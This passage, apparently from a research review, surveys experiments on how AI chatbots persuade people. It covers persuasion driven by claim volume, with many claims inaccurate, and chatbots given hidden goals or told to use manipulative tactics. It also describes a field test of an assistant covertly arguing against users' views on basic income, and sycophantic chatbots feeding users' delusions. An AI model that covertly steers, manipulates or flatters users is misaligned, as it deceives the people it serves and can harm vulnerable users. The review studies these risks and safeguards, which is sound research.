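This result covers only part of what adaptive systems do. Every model in these experiments could respond to the person's replies, with or without a profile, so the 0.43 points are what a profile adds to whatever the model picks up during the conversation. None of the models had information about which arguments had worked on the person in earlier conversations, which an adaptive system could remember.

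Trying to learn more about the person during the conversation didn't help either. One of the eight sets of instructions told the model to draw out the user's views before arguing, a method that human campaigners call deep canvassing. Those instructions did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, and so did instructions to appeal to the user's moral values. This fits the results of MindGames, where o3 persuaded people while asking them very little.

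### More claims, and more false ones

The most effective instruction to the model was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more claims also persuaded more. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

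However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as more relevant claims or better wording.

Many of the claims the models made were false. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations, models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

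The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims had no detectable effect on persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in ten minutes may run out of ones it can state accurately.

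People don't seem to notice when a persuader makes false claims. In later experiments on human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones. Theories that assume a sender can hide facts but can't fake them therefore don't describe these conversations, even though the models weren't instructed to lie.

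### Compared with skilled people

The 2026 experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three of the four studies, the topic was one of ten British policy questions. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

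The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best in most groups could win £1,000, and the debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the policy questions themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. The canvassers typically had some 10,000 conversations behind them. AI was more persuasive than every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
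|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row uses only the AI conversations from the same study. Calculated that way, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

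Coached debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for luck.

AI's lead over human debaters disappeared when its messages were limited to about the length and speed of theirs. Unrestricted AI messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI persuaders to about 55 words per message and delayed each message by about 92 seconds. The estimated difference in persuasion between these AI persuaders and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than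 two points either way.

The restriction cut the AI's output from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350 but reduced its effect by only about 30%. A few short paragraphs from a chatbot can apparently produce most of the effect of a longer conversation.

The researchers attribute AI's lead mainly to the number of claims it made, which fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation under the restriction. People who talked with the restricted AI also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the results, because the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation and were just as persuasive as the restricted AI. The experiment also changed message length and speed together, and a long message that arrives instantly may work partly because the reader has less opportunity to think of objections.

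In the fourth study, persuaders tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by 7 pence. So AI's lead extends beyond answers on a rating scale to donations, although £1 is a small amount and the money came from the study.

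All of these people were paid to take part in the conversation. The persuaders were strangers to them, and a friend or a doctor might have changed their minds more.

### Manipulative tactics added little

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 3 Pro to test whether manipulation would work even better than facts and evidence. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting people to prefer the riskier of two investment funds, but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. Another version was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The control group only read one-sided cards.

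Among people who started out on the other side, these shares ended up on the side that the chatbot or the cards were promoting:

| Topic | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The chatbots did best on investments, where a conversation can explain technical details that a card doesn't. In the health studies, the chatbot without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it cautious about health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users. Results in India often differed from those in Britain and the United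 States, so none of these percentages is likely to hold everywhere.

Instructions to manipulate changed how the chatbot talked much more than they changed what people believed. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where the tactics appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies with the instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. Across all three topics, the versions differed on three of the twelve outcomes, one on investments and two on health.

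Some tactics may backfire. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged some other group or cast doubt on the user's sources. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the language model that did the counting agreed with human judges on only 57% of difficult cases.

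Looking for manipulative language is therefore not enough to protect users. A chatbot with a hidden goal can move people nearly as far without such language, and the goal won't be visible in any single reply.

### How much remains after months

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that one month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

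In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted the participants in their comparison of AI with human experts, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

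The two follow-ups used different models and different political questions, so together they don't show how a single effect fades over time. Still, it seems more likely that most of the loss comes in the first weeks and a small part of the change lasts than that the effect keeps shrinking by 60% every month. At that rate, practically nothing would be left after ten months. Given the margin of error, the lasting part could be anywhere from 3% to 26% of the original effect.

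A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found no fading. In it, 53 people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts that a person had rated above the midpoint, and for a stricter view of acts rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts first rated above the midpoint fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and then to 6.8 at the return session. The average for acts first rated below the midpoint, based on only 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

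Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time, but the changes between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant. Very high and very low ratings also tend to move toward the middle when people answer again, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing. That shift wouldn't fade, so it could be mistaken for a lasting effect of the chatbot. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out. Even so, the study is too small to outweigh the fading found among thousands of people.

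Participants talked to both the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, and found the persuasive one no more convincing. The researchers conclude from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but didn't ask them directly.

### New information, or something else?

We would expect some of these results if people were updating on new information. Facts work better than appeals to values, and manipulative tactics add little. AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew little about the question (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among the better informed). Hackenburg and colleagues connect their findings to earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

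But people who apply Bayes' theorem and know how the chatbot picks its facts shouldn't move toward its side on average, and these participants moved 9.4 points toward it. The use of approval ratings instead of probabilities doesn't fully explain this shift. If a person's values stay the same, and her approval of a policy rises in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to work, her average approval shouldn't move either.

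The simplest explanation is that people mistook one-sided evidence for a fair sample, like the user who saw 40 rounds of hand-picked facts. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure what people believed about how the model chose its arguments, so their experiments can't show whether people misunderstood what the chatbot was doing or made a mistake in reasoning.

The fading is also hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating. A Bayesian who could predict that her view would drift most of the way back within a month should never have moved that far. People may drift back because they forget the facts, or because they never fully believed what they said right after the conversation. Shen and colleagues note that ratings taken immediately afterwards can't separate a lasting change of view from temporary compliance. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months can't be mere compliance,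 which is a good argument about the 14% that remained but doesn't explain why the rest faded.

It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A Bayesian could respond in either of the first two ways. The third is a mental shortcut that a chatbot can exploit by padding its list.

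Several fairly simple experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could tell half the participants that the chatbot picked its side by a coin toss and will mention only facts that favor it. If the average shift toward its side then fell to zero, the problem would be what people assume about the chatbot. If it didn't, the problem would be how they reason.
- They could have the chatbot describe one study in three different ways and compare this with three separate studies. If both moved people equally far, people would be counting claims without asking whether they were independent.
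- At a follow-up, they could remind half the participants of the arguments they had heard. If the effect came back, people had forgotten the evidence. If it didn't, they had either rejected it or never accepted it.
- They could pay people for giving accurate probabilities, so that nobody gains by answering just to please the researchers.

Asking people for their beliefs during the conversation, as Moore and colleagues did, would also help. They showed that this is practical even when people speak with the chatbot aloud, though only 24 of their 171 participants spoke to it. Researchers could also apply Augenblick and Rabin's movement test if they recorded people's probabilities at every step and again months later.

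In existing experiments, an openly persuasive conversation usually moves people by around 10 points out of 100. The one that Velez and colleagues tested in an experiment with 1,406 people also had a clear effect. In all these cases, the participants had agreed to the conversation, and it stayed on the subject. These results provide a benchmark, but they can't settle how far an AI system can steer a person's beliefs over repeated conversations.

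## How far weeks of conversation move people

A company that wanted to change its users' views covertly would have to do it during everyday use, such as when they plan trips or ask about their taxes, rather than in paid ten-minute discussions of politics. Velez and colleagues tested how well this works in a 12-week field experiment published in November 2026.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 signed up. People who already used another chatbot could bring along a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the assistant. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for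 the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people got a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary version.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, mention UBI in passing, and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation. Every participant earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

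| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

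The margin of error for the covert effect runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so the effect is small even at the top of that range. The one-point change in support could easily be due to chance.

### Why so little got through

The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had come across the subject. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and began suggesting conversations about money. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of UBI.

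Some mentions of UBI contained no argument, and only 44% of the group ever received an argument for the instructed side. People averaged 1.2 conversations containing such an argument over eight weeks. The sentences about UBI typically totaled 54 words per conversation, so the average person read about 65 words of argument in all, compared with 212 in the single overt conversation.

To estimate the effect on the people it reached, Velez and colleagues didn't simply compare those who had received an argument with those who hadn't. People who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from others in many ways. Instead, they used the random assignment. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received an argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected nobody else, the whole average effect came from this 51%, so

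effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and a factor of five remains.

Part of the remaining difference may be due to the effect fading over time. In the 24 hours before the final survey, some people had a conversation that offered an opening to mention UBI. For them, the estimated effect of being reached was 0.14 SD, about twice as large. These people weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. The rest of the difference is probably because a brief aside in a chat about something else gives a person much less to think about than a conversation on the subject.

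The effect showed no sign of growing. The researchers asked one question about UBI every week, and the groups did not differ detectably in any of the seven surveys during the eight weeks. Having more persuasive conversations did not seem to increase the effect either. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on to predict how often UBI would come up for that person. The third of people with the highest predictions went on to receive 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the effect was no larger for people with higher predictions.

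These two results rule out a snowballing effect over eight weeks, but not a slow accumulation. Each weekly estimate had a margin of error about as large as the entire final effect, so slow growth would not have shown up. And if every persuasive conversation had added the same small amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, a difference too small for the experiment to detect.

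### When the user brings up the subject

An earlier test on the same platform showed a much larger effect. In July, before the UBI experiment, the researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 people to an assistant with one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health. One instruction told the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health without revealing that it was taking a side, and the other told it to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with the assistant.

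The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations (SD) compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10 SD, and over the following five weeks it was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD. After nine weeks, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Velez and colleagues consider this test similar to an overt conversation because people had been told what to talk about, but the assistant still hid its aim. Hidden persuasion can evidently work reasonably well once the user is discussing the subject, so a patient operator might do better by slanting answers to relevant questions than by slipping in remarks.

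However, people rarely ask relevant questions. On the researchers' platform, 0.04% of conversations touched on abortion, 0.3% on immigration and 0.7% on the war in Iran. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and nearly 6% concerned politics or social issues more broadly. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss politics or social issues in about 30 conversations a year, but elections in only two or three. The people who raise politics most often tend to have the firmest views.

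### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. They trusted it as much as the control group did and used it as often during the experiment, but they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each).

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. A company could get a larger effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but users and outside auditors would then notice more easily. The figures in the table are consistent with this. In both versions, the change in views was roughly a quarter of the increase in suspicion, so hiding the persuasion doesn't seem to have produced much more influence for the same amount of suspicion. This comparison is rough because the covert effect is so uncertain.

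Real users might notice less than these participants did, because they get no warning like the one in the study's consent form, which mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information.

### A fixed instruction

The experiment tested persistence but barely tested adaptation. The hidden instruction stayed the same for all eight weeks. It gave each person a side based on their earlier answers, and everyone on the same side got identical wording. The weekly surveys recorded each person's current view of UBI, but the instruction didn't use the results. It didn't tell the assistant to find out which arguments had worked on someone, drop those that had failed, or wait for a day when the person seemed more receptive.

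The researchers optimized the wording beforehand by replaying real conversations with different versions. They scored these versions on how often UBI came up, how natural it sounded, and whether the two sides got equal treatment, but not on whether anyone's view changed.

An adaptive version would also have had very little to learn from. The prosecutor needed about 12 cases to find the judge's threshold, while the average person in the covert group had 1.2 persuasive conversations. At that pace, a chatbot would need years to learn about a user's view of UBI, unless it could draw on what the user said about other subjects.

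Velez and colleagues discuss other limitations. They chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to keep chatting, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began. The researchers also relied on an instruction alone, whereas a company could train its model to persuade or steer its searches toward slanted sources. They canceled a survey planned for four weeks after the study ended because the effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

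### A persuader that people learn to doubt

Repetition can also make a persuader less effective. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people earned money for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. On each question, a chat partner argued for one of the answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person who earned a bonus for persuading the quiz taker. The partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and quiz takers knew only that the partner's input might not be helpful.

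| Quiz takers who chose the partner's answer | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Partner argued for the right answer | 89% | 85% |
| Partner argued for the wrong answer | 46% | 35% |
| All questions | 68% | 60% |

Claude's success rate fell by about one percentage point per question, from roughly 72% on the first to 63% on the tenth, while the human persuaders' rate stayed the same. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When it argued for the right one, the decline was small enough that it could be due to chance. A second experiment, with DeepSeek-V3, showed the same pattern.

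Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's success rate dropped from 73% to 61% after quiz takers had seen through one of its wrong arguments, meaning that they stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer. The rate for human persuaders barely changed after quiz takers had seen through one of theirs. The researchers conclude that people learned to discount the AI. Its style may have contributed, because both models repeated the same rhetorical patterns far more often than the human persuaders did.

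Still, people learned slowly. The partner argued for a randomly chosen answer, so its position was no evidence of which answer was right. Someone who ignored the chat, or who recognized every wrong argument, would have agreed with the partner half the time. After ten questions, people still agreed with it well over half the time. They could also check Claude's claims against what they already knew, which is harder to do with arguments about UBI.

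A similar decline can occur within one long conversation. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues ran, people became less likely to change their stance as the exchange went on, and they rarely changed it after the twentieth turn.

Adding up the effects of separate conversations would therefore overestimate how far a chatbot can move people in a month. But the decline in the quiz depended on people noticing that the chatbot gave wrong answers. A chatbot that is almost always right, and misleads people only on questions they can't check, would give them little reason to doubt it.

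### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Some effects do build up with familiarity. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much the model tried to form a relationship with the user by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. A positive amount made the model warm and chatty, with simulated emotions and claims of personal experience, and a negative amount made it cool and formal. Unlike an instruction, this setting was hard for users to override by asking the model to behave differently.

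The table compares the warm versions with the cool ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What people reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI understood them | +10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| They would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The AI was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
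| AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings | +4.9 |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people got bored with the warm versions and partly because they grew to like the cool ones.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased over the month for everyone, and more steeply with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood, and about 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. At the end, the researchers announced that the servers would shut down and let people finish at once or stay to say goodbye. Forty-four percent stayed, though they earned nothing extra for it.

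Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 language models and reported that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most effective setting. A month of conversations with a warm version made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

### Memory mattered less than expected

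Kirk and colleagues also randomly gave half the participants a model that remembered their earlier conversations. People noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the model without memory. But memory made the model no more likable, engaging or helpful. It did make people see the AI as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and as more conscious (5 points).

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined personalization more closely. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For one group, the chatbot had access to the previous days' conversations. For another, it had a profile of each user based on a detailed questionnaire. For a third, it had no information about the user.

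In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalization sped up almost none of these changes. On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to follow the advice than the third group, and the group with profiles had made up only about half of the difference by the fifth day. The chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its memory can't explain the memory group's lower willingness. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the instructions on how to personalize were the cause.

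People in all groups disclosed more about themselves each day, but the number of disclosures grew about 60% faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. People didn't report being more open with the chatbot that had memory, so they may not have noticed that they were disclosing more. For a sender that needs to learn about the receiver, these extra disclosures could matter more than any direct effect of memory on trust.

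Everyone in this study used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of five days of conversation from the effect of answering the same questionnaire five times. It also measured trust and willingness to take advice, not whether anyone adopted a particular opinion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found a similar trend in how people talked to an AI about misinformation. Their rate of agreement with the AI rose from 21% to 29% over four weeks, while their independent thinking showed no measurable improvement. Agreeing more with a source that is usually right is reasonable, but it makes people easier to mislead if the source becomes less reliable.

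### Beliefs that nobody argued for

The change in beliefs about AI consciousness is the clearest case of weeks of conversation shifting an opinion about the world. Every weekday for a month, whatever the topic, the warm model behaved as if it had feelings and experiences, though it had no instruction to argue that AI is conscious. The assistant in the UBI experiment could bring up its subject only when the conversation allowed it, and then only for a sentence or two. A chatbot may therefore influence beliefs more when its manner conveys them in every reply than when it has to bring them up.

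The size of this change is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues compared warm versions with cool ones, so some of the 4.9 points may come from cool versions making people less inclined to believe in AI consciousness.

They found no such change in a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, and concluded that the change takes repeated contact. But they questioned this group a month after the conversation and the four-week group on the last day, so a single conversation may have had an effect that wore off.

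Kirk and colleagues collected data directly relevant to political persuasion but left the results for a separate paper. Half the participants discussed UK policies with the model, which argued for each policy, and rated their support before and after every conversation. The researchers also left for that paper the results of weekly attempts to change people's moral judgments and to get them to donate to charity. Because people chose from 25 policy topics, the policy data may show the effect of many single conversations better than that of repeated pressure on one belief.

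Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) did keep each person on one subject in *Talk2AI*. In their study, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Each person talked to the same model throughout, either GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large. The researchers published the conversations and survey answers, which could help show how arguments develop over several weeks.

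They are much less suited to measuring persuasion:

- After each conversation, people rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion. They may not know, and the rating doesn't show in which direction they moved.
- Everyone talked to a model, so there is no comparison with people who didn't.
- The models had instructions to point out fallacies and stay on the subject, not to argue for a particular conclusion.
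- Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations. Those who found the chatbot annoying or unconvincing may have been the first to leave.

### Delusional spirals

Some people reportedly moved much further than these modest averages and lost touch with reality during long chatbot use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 such people. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. About half the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the supposed discovery that the AI was sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

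The researchers defined 28 kinds of behavior and had a Gemini model check every message for them. They found that:

- more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way;
- in 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas;
- in 21% of their messages, they presented themselves as sentient;
- users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

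The Gemini model's labels matched the majority view of human raters in 78% of a test sample, so these figures are approximate. Where the researchers could identify the model, most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which was known to flatter users. GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusional content, but the researchers had too few chats with it to compare the two models.

Chat logs record what each side said and in what order. They show that these chatbots often elaborated on strange ideas instead of challenging them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. This looks like the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, in which a chatbot strengthens whatever the user has just said.

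Logs can't show what the person would have believed without the chatbot. For instance, messages that expressed romantic interest tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. The romance may have kept people talking, but people already inclined to talk for hours may have been more likely to turn to romance. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so some of the patterns they found may be common in harmless conversations too.

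### What case reports add

Doctors can examine the person as well as the chats, and their reports show that several causes may be involved. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors attributed the manic episode itself to drugs.

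*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Over the previous three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. Given this timing, the chatbot may have contributed. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and either an infection or a lack of sleep can cause confusion and hallucinations.

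In cases like these, the chatbot could have started the delusion, made an existing one worse, or only supplied its subject matter, as radio and television did for earlier patients. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a provisional mechanism in which a person's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. The review *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Most reports include neither a structured psychiatric assessment nor any follow-up, so it is often unclear whether the person was already ill.

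A chatbot could still do real damage in such cases, even if it isn't the original cause. Someone who is becoming manic may recover sooner if the people around him question his ideas, whereas a chatbot might spend all night agreeing with him.

### How common are they?

Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases. Moore and colleagues found their participants through a support group, journalists and public announcements, and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so their percentages describe conversations that had already gone wrong. They also mention Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Those notes are a larger and less selective source, but they can leave out chatbot use when the psychiatrist doesn't ask about it or the patient doesn't mention it.

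Coincidence is another difficulty. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among a billion users, that would be 200,000 people a year, many of whom would have talked to a chatbot about their delusions beforehand. Even thousands of genuine cases like these wouldn't by themselves show that chatbots had increased the total number of episodes.

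The experiments can't settle the question either, because they are too small to detect rare harm. If none of 2,000 participants in a trial developed a delusion, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 1.5 million people in a billion. Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. The average effect of 0.034 SD in the UBI experiment could come from one person in thirty moving by a full SD while the rest didn't move.

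The conversations in the experiments also differed from those in the spirals. Participants talked to the chatbot for minutes a day, often on subjects the researchers had chosen, and in the UBI experiment the chatbot argued against what they believed. In the spirals, people talked for as long as they liked about whatever absorbed them most, the chatbot agreed with them, and no operator had chosen the beliefs they ended up with. A chatbot that can barely change people's views on UBI in eight weeks may still be able to push a few of them much further in a direction they were already going.

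Researchers can't ethically try to give people delusions, but AI companies could compare what happens to users of different models. When a company replaces a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, the date of the switch has nothing to do with any user's health. If signs of delusional thinking repeatedly became rarer across all users right after such switches, that would be fairly strong evidence that the chatbot's behavior matters. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, who could also start to estimate how often spirals occur.

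## What can keep a user from being steered

In the selective-facts example, the informed user learned the truth even though the chatbot picked its messages to hide it, while the trusting user became sure of a falsehood. One safeguard is to tell users how the chatbot picks its messages, and another is to make it pick them the way users already assume it does. Other safeguards involve a third party, such as a rival source, an auditor or a regulator.

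### Warning the user

Warnings are meant to restore the premise that the receiver knows how the sender chooses its messages. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants then talked with a chatbot that argued against their view, or for a randomly chosen side if they had started near the middle.

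| Chatbot and topic | Warning | Reduction in attitude change (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, housing policy | General | 1.8 points |
| Grok 4.5, one of 15 political questions | General | 3.2 points |
| Grok 4.5, one of 15 political questions | General, plus the side the chatbot would take | 3.5 points |

The 3.2-point reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. That percentage depends on how the results are averaged. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average, though the two averages weight the topics differently. The warnings did not detectably lower general trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot was on made no clear difference, perhaps because they could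 work it out from the first reply.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, went further and showed some people the chatbot's actual instructions. Their 1,500 British participants talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign:

| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
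| A label saying "AI-generated" | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's side, its method and its instruction to hide its goal | 6.3 points |

People learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no benefit from labels on written messages.

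People who saw the instructions knew nearly as much about the disclosure rule as the judge did, and they still moved by 6.3 points. This suggests that ignorance of the chatbot's aims explains only part of its influence. It doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and those issues may have good arguments that few people have heard. Some of the shift may also be ordinary drift, since no group skipped the conversation.

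Warnings can also make people less likely to accept accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to make anything up. Some participants first read a warning that the chatbot's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added true details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

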